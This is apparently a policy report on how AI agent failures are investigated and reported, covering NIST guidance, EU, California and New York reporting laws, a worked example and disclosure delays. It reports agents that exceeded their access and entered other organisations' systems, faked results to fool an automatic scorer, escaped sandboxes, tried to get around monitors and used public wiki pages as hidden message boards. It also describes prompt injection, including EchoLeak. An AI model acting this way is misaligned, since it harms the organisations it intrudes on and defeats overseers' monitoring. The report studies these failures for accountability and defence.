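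A second complaint is that the four layers in practice 3 omit identity, meaning the accounts, tokens and permissions an agent uses to act on other systems. A service that an agent logs into keeps its own record of the visit, which the agent usually cannot change. The executive's company sells security services, but others share his concern. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's workshop called for stronger control of the accounts and credentials that agents use.

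NIST's plans partly address the executive's complaint that the central definition excludes prompt injection. At the May workshop, Raunak and Cihon proposed one line of work on attacks against AI systems, including prompt injection, and another on harm from misuse or malfunction. The October practices cover part of the second. Until NIST finishes the work on attacks, a company whose agent obeyed a planted instruction has to look elsewhere for guidance.

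The document's audience is also unclear. It is mainly for developers, but the NSA "strongly" encourages every organisation that uses AI to adopt the practices. The agency's press release also describes control incidents as actions with real-world impacts, while the document's definition includes incidents that affect no outside party. A company that relied on the press release might not record contained incidents.

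The document sets no penalty for a company that ignores all ten practices, but the lawyers in National Law Review expect the practices to become the standard for judging whether a company designed and used an agent reasonably. They advise companies to work out before an incident how to preserve evidence while meeting their privacy obligations. They also point out that the agencies do not mention legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. A company that fears a lawsuit may write a less candid report on what went wrong.

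### The case for starting with voluntary practices

Agencies can publish guidance faster than legislatures pass most laws. The agencies published these practices 87 days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. They expect new technical solutions to keep changing how companies carry out the practices, so a law that fixed today's methods could soon require the wrong ones. Such a law would also need an agreed scale of severity, which does not yet exist. Even TechRadar's critic praises the agencies for building on frameworks that security teams have used for years.

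Voluntary arrangements may also produce more candour about near misses. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, separates information sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society so that all can learn, while reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority. Developers may describe near misses more freely when sharing information, much as pilots do in NASA's confidential system.

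These arguments are strongest for technical controls, because a developer knows its own systems best and suffers some of the harm when they fail. They are weaker for notifying victims, because a company that stays silent avoids embarrassment while the organisation its agent entered keeps using credentials that have been stolen or blames someone else for the intrusion. Outsiders also have no power to check whether a company has followed voluntary practices.

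### Revising the incident-response standard

On 2 November 2026, NIST took its next step by publishing Internal Report 8621, announced in its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The report summarises a meeting on 14 May at which more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere discussed whether the usual methods for handling computer incidents work for AI. In an abstract published by NIST (2026), Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services argued that every phase of incident response needs rethinking when the asset under attack is a model or an agent.

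The participants found several weaknesses in those methods. Investigators normally try to reproduce a fault, but an AI system can respond differently to similar conditions. Responders often contain an intrusion by disconnecting one computer, but this may not stop an agent with access to several connected services, so they may have to cancel its permissions everywhere. The evidence may belong to a model provider, a cloud company or a reseller whose contract doesn't require it to hand it over. ExecutiveGov reports that participants wanted contracts to cover incident notices, audit rights and the supply of evidence.

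They also recognised that investigators need an agent's prompts, outputs and tool calls, but that those records can contain customers' private information, according to MeriTalk. The October practices leave companies to manage this conflict.

NIST plans to revise SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response. It is considering a Part A on cyberattacks involving AI systems and a Part B on harm from misuse, malfunction or other unintended actions. If it produces both, a prompt injection would mainly fall under Part A and the deletion at PocketOS under Part B. NIST also intends to examine its guides to logging and information sharing, and to set up a standing group where companies and officials can exchange lessons.

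The plan has no deadlines. The current edition of the guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaced one from 2012 and took a year to go from draft to final version. If the next revision takes as long, developers will probably have replaced the models behind the 2026 incidents before it is finished. Until then, organisations that use agents have the May guidance for setting them up and the October practices, written mainly for other readers, for dealing with an agent that goes wrong.

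## Who must be told when an agent fails, and how soon?

Under the main AI reporting laws in the EU, California and New York, a company usually has to report an incident only if an agent caused serious harm. It may not have to report an agent that opened files it had no right to see. When a report is required, the time limit starts when the company discovers the incident, even if the agent acted months earlier. The report goes to a public authority, and none of these laws requires the company to tell the organisation whose files the agent opened.

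### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act imposes two reporting duties, which can fall on different companies. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, which EU law treats as a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models. If a software firm builds a high-risk recruitment agent on another company's model, the firm may have to report under Article 73 and the model's developer under Article 55. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* advises companies subject to both duties to align their procedures.

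Developers can meet the Article 55 duty by following a voluntary code of practice. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The code's reporting deadlines depend on the harm, with two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the two-day limit applies even if the developer only reasonably suspects that its model was the cause.

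California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (those trained with the most computing power) to report "critical safety incidents". There are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without authorisation, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident;
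- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles California's law but sets a much shorter reporting deadline. Illinois also has a measure, SB 315, which a developer would have to check separately.

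| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it, and what the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious harm to people, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority, or in some cases the EU's AI Office; no general duty to publish |
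| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | A serious incident involving the model | 2 to 15 days from awareness | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities; confidential |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | One of the four critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
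| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours from determining that one occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which issues yearly reports |

The Article 73 limits come from the current text in the European Commission's *Article 73*. They matter less in practice than the others for now, because the EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July.

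After the first report, a developer under the code must update the authorities every four weeks until the incident is resolved and send a final report within 60 days of its resolution, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause.

### A worked example

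Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a large American developer's agent opens internal files on a European ministry's server while collecting statistics. The files contain no personal data, and nobody is hurt. The developer sells the model in the EU. On 20 April, 50 days later, an employee discovers the access while searching old logs.

| Law | Is a report due? | Deadline if it is | Days since the access |
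|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | No, because a research agent of this kind is not a high-risk system | 5 May | 65 |
| EU code | Arguable: it depends on whether this is a "serious" breach | 25 April | 55 |
| California | No, unless the agent deceived its developer | 5 May | 65 |
| New York | Probably no, for the same reason | 23 April | 53 |

If the developer has a duty to report, it most likely comes from the EU code. An agent that gets past a government's access controls has plainly breached its security. But the AI Act defines serious incidents by their consequences, so a breach that involved only a few internal files may not count as serious. The European Commission's draft guidance doesn't settle the question, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the guidance applies only to Article 73. A cautious developer would report anyway, since under the code a report is not an admission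 of wrongdoing.

The code applies to a model's whole lifecycle, including development before release. The developer might still argue that an unreleased model is exempt because the EU duty falls on companies that put models on the market, but that would be risky.

In California and New York, the result could depend on whether the logs contain evidence that the agent hid its access from the developer's monitoring. If they do, the case might fit the fourth kind of critical safety incident, but the developer would also have to conclude that the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Few people would conclude that from a search for statistics. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident occurred, so a week spent working out what the agent did could delay the deadline by a week.

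Who must be told, and how soon, depends more on what the failure affects than on how the agent behaved. If the same agent had seriously and irreversibly disrupted a hospital network, the code's limit would be two days. If the files had held patients' records, the developer would also have to consider fundamental rights, for which the code allows 15 days, and European data-protection law, which has its own notification requirements.

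It is harder to tell whether California's law applies to the Hugging Face attack. Nobody was injured, and no one has estimated the damage at anywhere near $1 billion. The attack might still qualify as deception because some agents faked results, but lawyers could argue over whether the automatic scorer those agents were apparently trying to fool counts as a developer's "controls or monitoring".

A second problem is that the clock starts when a developer learns of an incident, so one that never searches its logs may avoid reports that a more thorough developer would have to file. "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them," Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told Bloomberg in Gallagher, Manson and Robertson's *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*. The EU code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to monitor news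 reports, research and incident databases, and to give outsiders a way to report incidents. Those sources would not reveal an intrusion that both the developer and the victim had missed.

### Seventy days

Companies have mostly disclosed agent failures voluntarily and slowly. On 30 October, Manifold's ledger held 59 incidents that took place between July 2025 and September 2026. Manifold found a median of 70 days between an agent's first harmful action and the company's disclosure, according to IT Brew. Only 24% of the incidents (about 14) came with a full root cause, and 12% (about seven) with the exact model and version. Manifold sells security products for AI agents, so it benefits if customers believe that developers tell them too little.

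The true median is probably longer than 70 days. The ledger contains only disclosed incidents, and recent ones had little time to be disclosed. An incident from 1 September, for example, could appear by 30 October only if it was disclosed in less than 60 days. The ledger is missing incidents from that month that take longer to disclose, and some may never be disclosed.

The 70 days also combine two delays that need different remedies: the time before a company notices the failure and the time it then takes to tell the victim. In Anthropic's July cases, up to 114 of at most 120 days passed before the company noticed the failures. Better monitoring could have saved months, while a legal deadline running from discovery could have saved at most six days. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had recorded the access by 12 August but waited another 29 days to tell the Australian agency, and a deadline for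 telling victims would have shortened that wait.

Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-checking company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years". He also accepted that a company may need time to fix a weakness before describing it. That is a reason to delay a public account, but not a good reason to delay telling the affected organisation, which may need to cancel stolen credentials the same day.

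Private notices have reached far more organisations than the public record suggests. By 26 September, OpenAI alone had told more than 100 organisations that its agents might have affected them, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. In some cases, the agents had used public wiki pages as message boards, and the pages later needed cleaning up.

### From "incidents" to "breaches"

The figure of tens of thousands of incidents under investigation came from a single Axios article based on unnamed sources. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, describes the incidents as actions by models that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping sandboxes, creating message boards and trying to get around monitors.

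The sources counted failed attempts as well as successful ones, and most of the cases were not known to have caused any harm outside the company. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* later described the figure as a possible "tens of thousands of security breaches", although a breach normally means that somebody got into something, which many of these agents did not.

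A total in the tens of thousands is less surprising given how many tests developers run. Mills reports that large developers run hundreds of thousands or more. In one experiment, where the task could not be solved any other way, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts. Most tests are not built like that one, so this estimate can't be used to verify the sources' total, but it shows how a developer could reach a total that large without having as many victims.

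It also shows why a duty to report every incident would fail. A regulator that received 15,000 reports of blocked escapes might overlook the one in which an agent reached a real company. A useful law needs a threshold, which could be whether the agent got into someone else's system, regardless of the harm that followed. That rule would cover the worked example but not a contained escape attempt.

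### What investigators need

A reporting deadline is of little use if the report doesn't explain the failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods that aviation investigators use to trace an accident through a chain of causes. It sorts the causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors, such as training or faulty harness code, exist before the task begins. Contextual factors, such as vague instructions, excessive access or a planted command, are specific to the task. Cognitive errors occur as the agent works, though the term isn't meant to imply a human-like mind.

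In the worked example, the agent may have overlooked a notice that the ministry's files were restricted (an error of observation). It may have read the notice but wrongly inferred that researchers were exempt (understanding), or recognized that the files were off limits and opened them anyway (decision-making). The ministry's server would record the same request in all three cases, so an investigator would need the agent's own record to tell these errors apart.

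Ezell and colleagues divide the evidence into what a company should put in its report and what it should keep in case investigators ask.

| Evidence | What it can help explain | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs, including reasoning text | What the agent received, wrote and did | A redacted version | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and harness, with times and identifiers |
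| System details | Whether training, standing instructions or a recent update played a part | The exact model and version, public documentation and harmless settings | Change logs and training details; in severe cases, secure access to the model |
| Tool details | What the agent could reach and how each tool responded | Each tool's name, version and possible actions | Errors, how the agent gained access, and the tool's state before and after |

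Only 12% of the disclosures in Manifold's ledger named the exact model and version, though this is among the least sensitive items on this list. Without that information, another operator can't easily tell whether its own agent runs on the same model.

In 2025, researchers found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that allowed hidden instructions in an email to make it reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw and public notices described it, but outsiders still could not tell whether the model had misclassified the instructions as its user's or had classified them as foreign and followed them anyway. Ezell and colleagues would want the email, the model's reasoning and a record of changes to Copilot's defences, which would also help an investigator judge whether the fix was adequate.

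An agent's logs can be deleted before anyone knows they are needed as evidence. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its rules. If the agent in the worked example had belonged to a customer and had raised no alarm, its logs would have been deleted 20 days before anyone looked for them. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer keeps nothing. Longer retention would help investigators but also leave more private conversations in storage, so Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer for agents that do riskier work, such as making purchases or financial decisions.

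Some of the evidence is outside the company. SC Media's *Defend AI together, or fail alone*, an opinion column, points out that a web page containing a planted instruction can change or disappear, and urges companies to save what their agents read. A company can also keep logs and still miss a failure. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, told ITPro that OpenAI "had all the logs but still didn't catch any of this". That slightly overstates the case, because OpenAI's staff saw the June alert and let the run continue.

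Investigators may also struggle to find a tool that will handle the evidence. According to Gallagher and colleagues, Hugging Face analysed the attack with an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai because it could not rely on an American model.

### How much to make public

Agents built on the same model are likely to share its weaknesses, so the main reason to disclose a failure is that a detailed account from one operator can help others avoid it. A vague notice that an agent "behaved unexpectedly" doesn't help them, because they can't use it to test for the same fault.

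The objections to disclosure are valid for only some parts of the record. Full logs can hold customers' private information and the developer's trade secrets, and an exact account of how an agent got through a defence could help an attacker repeat it. Neither concern justifies withholding the model's version, the date, or the fact that a shared server connected agents that were supposed to be isolated. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, suggests following the practice for ordinary software flaws, which are listed in a public catalogue in a standard format. He would often tell the people using the software before the public.

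Confidential reporting lowers the risk to companies but also limits who can learn from failures. Ezell and colleagues warn that the few people with access to a full record, such as regulators, may lack the expertise to analyse it, and that the public then has no way to judge their work. They propose partial releases and regular reports on trends. California's yearly summaries will be reports of this kind. They may reveal a pattern, but an operator whose agent has a fault already reported elsewhere needs a warning sooner.

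Slides from a workshop that NIST held in May warn against reporting deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis, and against treating a reporting mandate as a substitute for the ability to respond. The slides present the work of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers whose members would have to meet such deadlines. The EU reasonably addresses the first concern in Article 73, which lets a company send an incomplete report on time and complete it later.

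In August the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, announced that it was drafting its own disclosure scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange. Participating companies would have to disclose certain agent failures and keep detailed records of them, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Unlike the state laws, the scheme could cover companies that only use agents. Its weakness is that joining is voluntary, so a company with something to hide could stay out.

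### Inquiries, an accord and a channel to Beijing

Officials began to use the cases in September 2026, some through legal powers and others through statements. In the clearest use of legal power, California Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence that the company must answer, in an investigation of incidents involving OpenAI and its models. Mawson also reports that Bonta and more than 20 other state attorneys general urged Congress, in a nonbinding letter, to regulate large AI models.

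The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection and competition law, is examining the whole AI industry. An official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so that disclosure cannot have prompted it. Senator Josh Hawley opened a Senate inquiry in September specifically over the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. The Senate can obtain documents and question executives in public, but it cannot fine a company.

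Opening an inquiry does not establish fault, which may be hard to prove. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Bloomberg that a mainstream security company that made similar mistakes could face lawsuits and possibly regulatory action. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler expects investigators to ask whether an agent understood that it was acting on real systems, because the answer may affect whether the company should have foreseen the harm and supervised the agent more closely. The firm adds that the answer alone would not settle any question of legal intent. A company would do better to show when its staff first had a warning, which is easier to prove than what an agent understood.

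The White House chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Auditors could still help if they can search the logs themselves, since the companies missed several of the 2026 cases for months. OpenAI's decision in September to pause training of its most capable models affected its work more immediately than the accord did, and no official had ordered it.

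Four days before the accord, after a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel between the two governments for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters. The governments set a November deadline for their next exchange.

Such a channel could reduce the risk that a government mistakes an agent's failure for foreign espionage. If an American company's agent entered a Chinese ministry's server, the US government could explain the failure before the Chinese government drew its own conclusion. But the US government would have to know about the failure first, and companies' incident reports to federal agencies are voluntary. A state report may go only to an emergency office in California. In the worked example, the developer didn't know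 about the intrusion for 50 days, and a US official asked about it during that time would have denied it in good faith.
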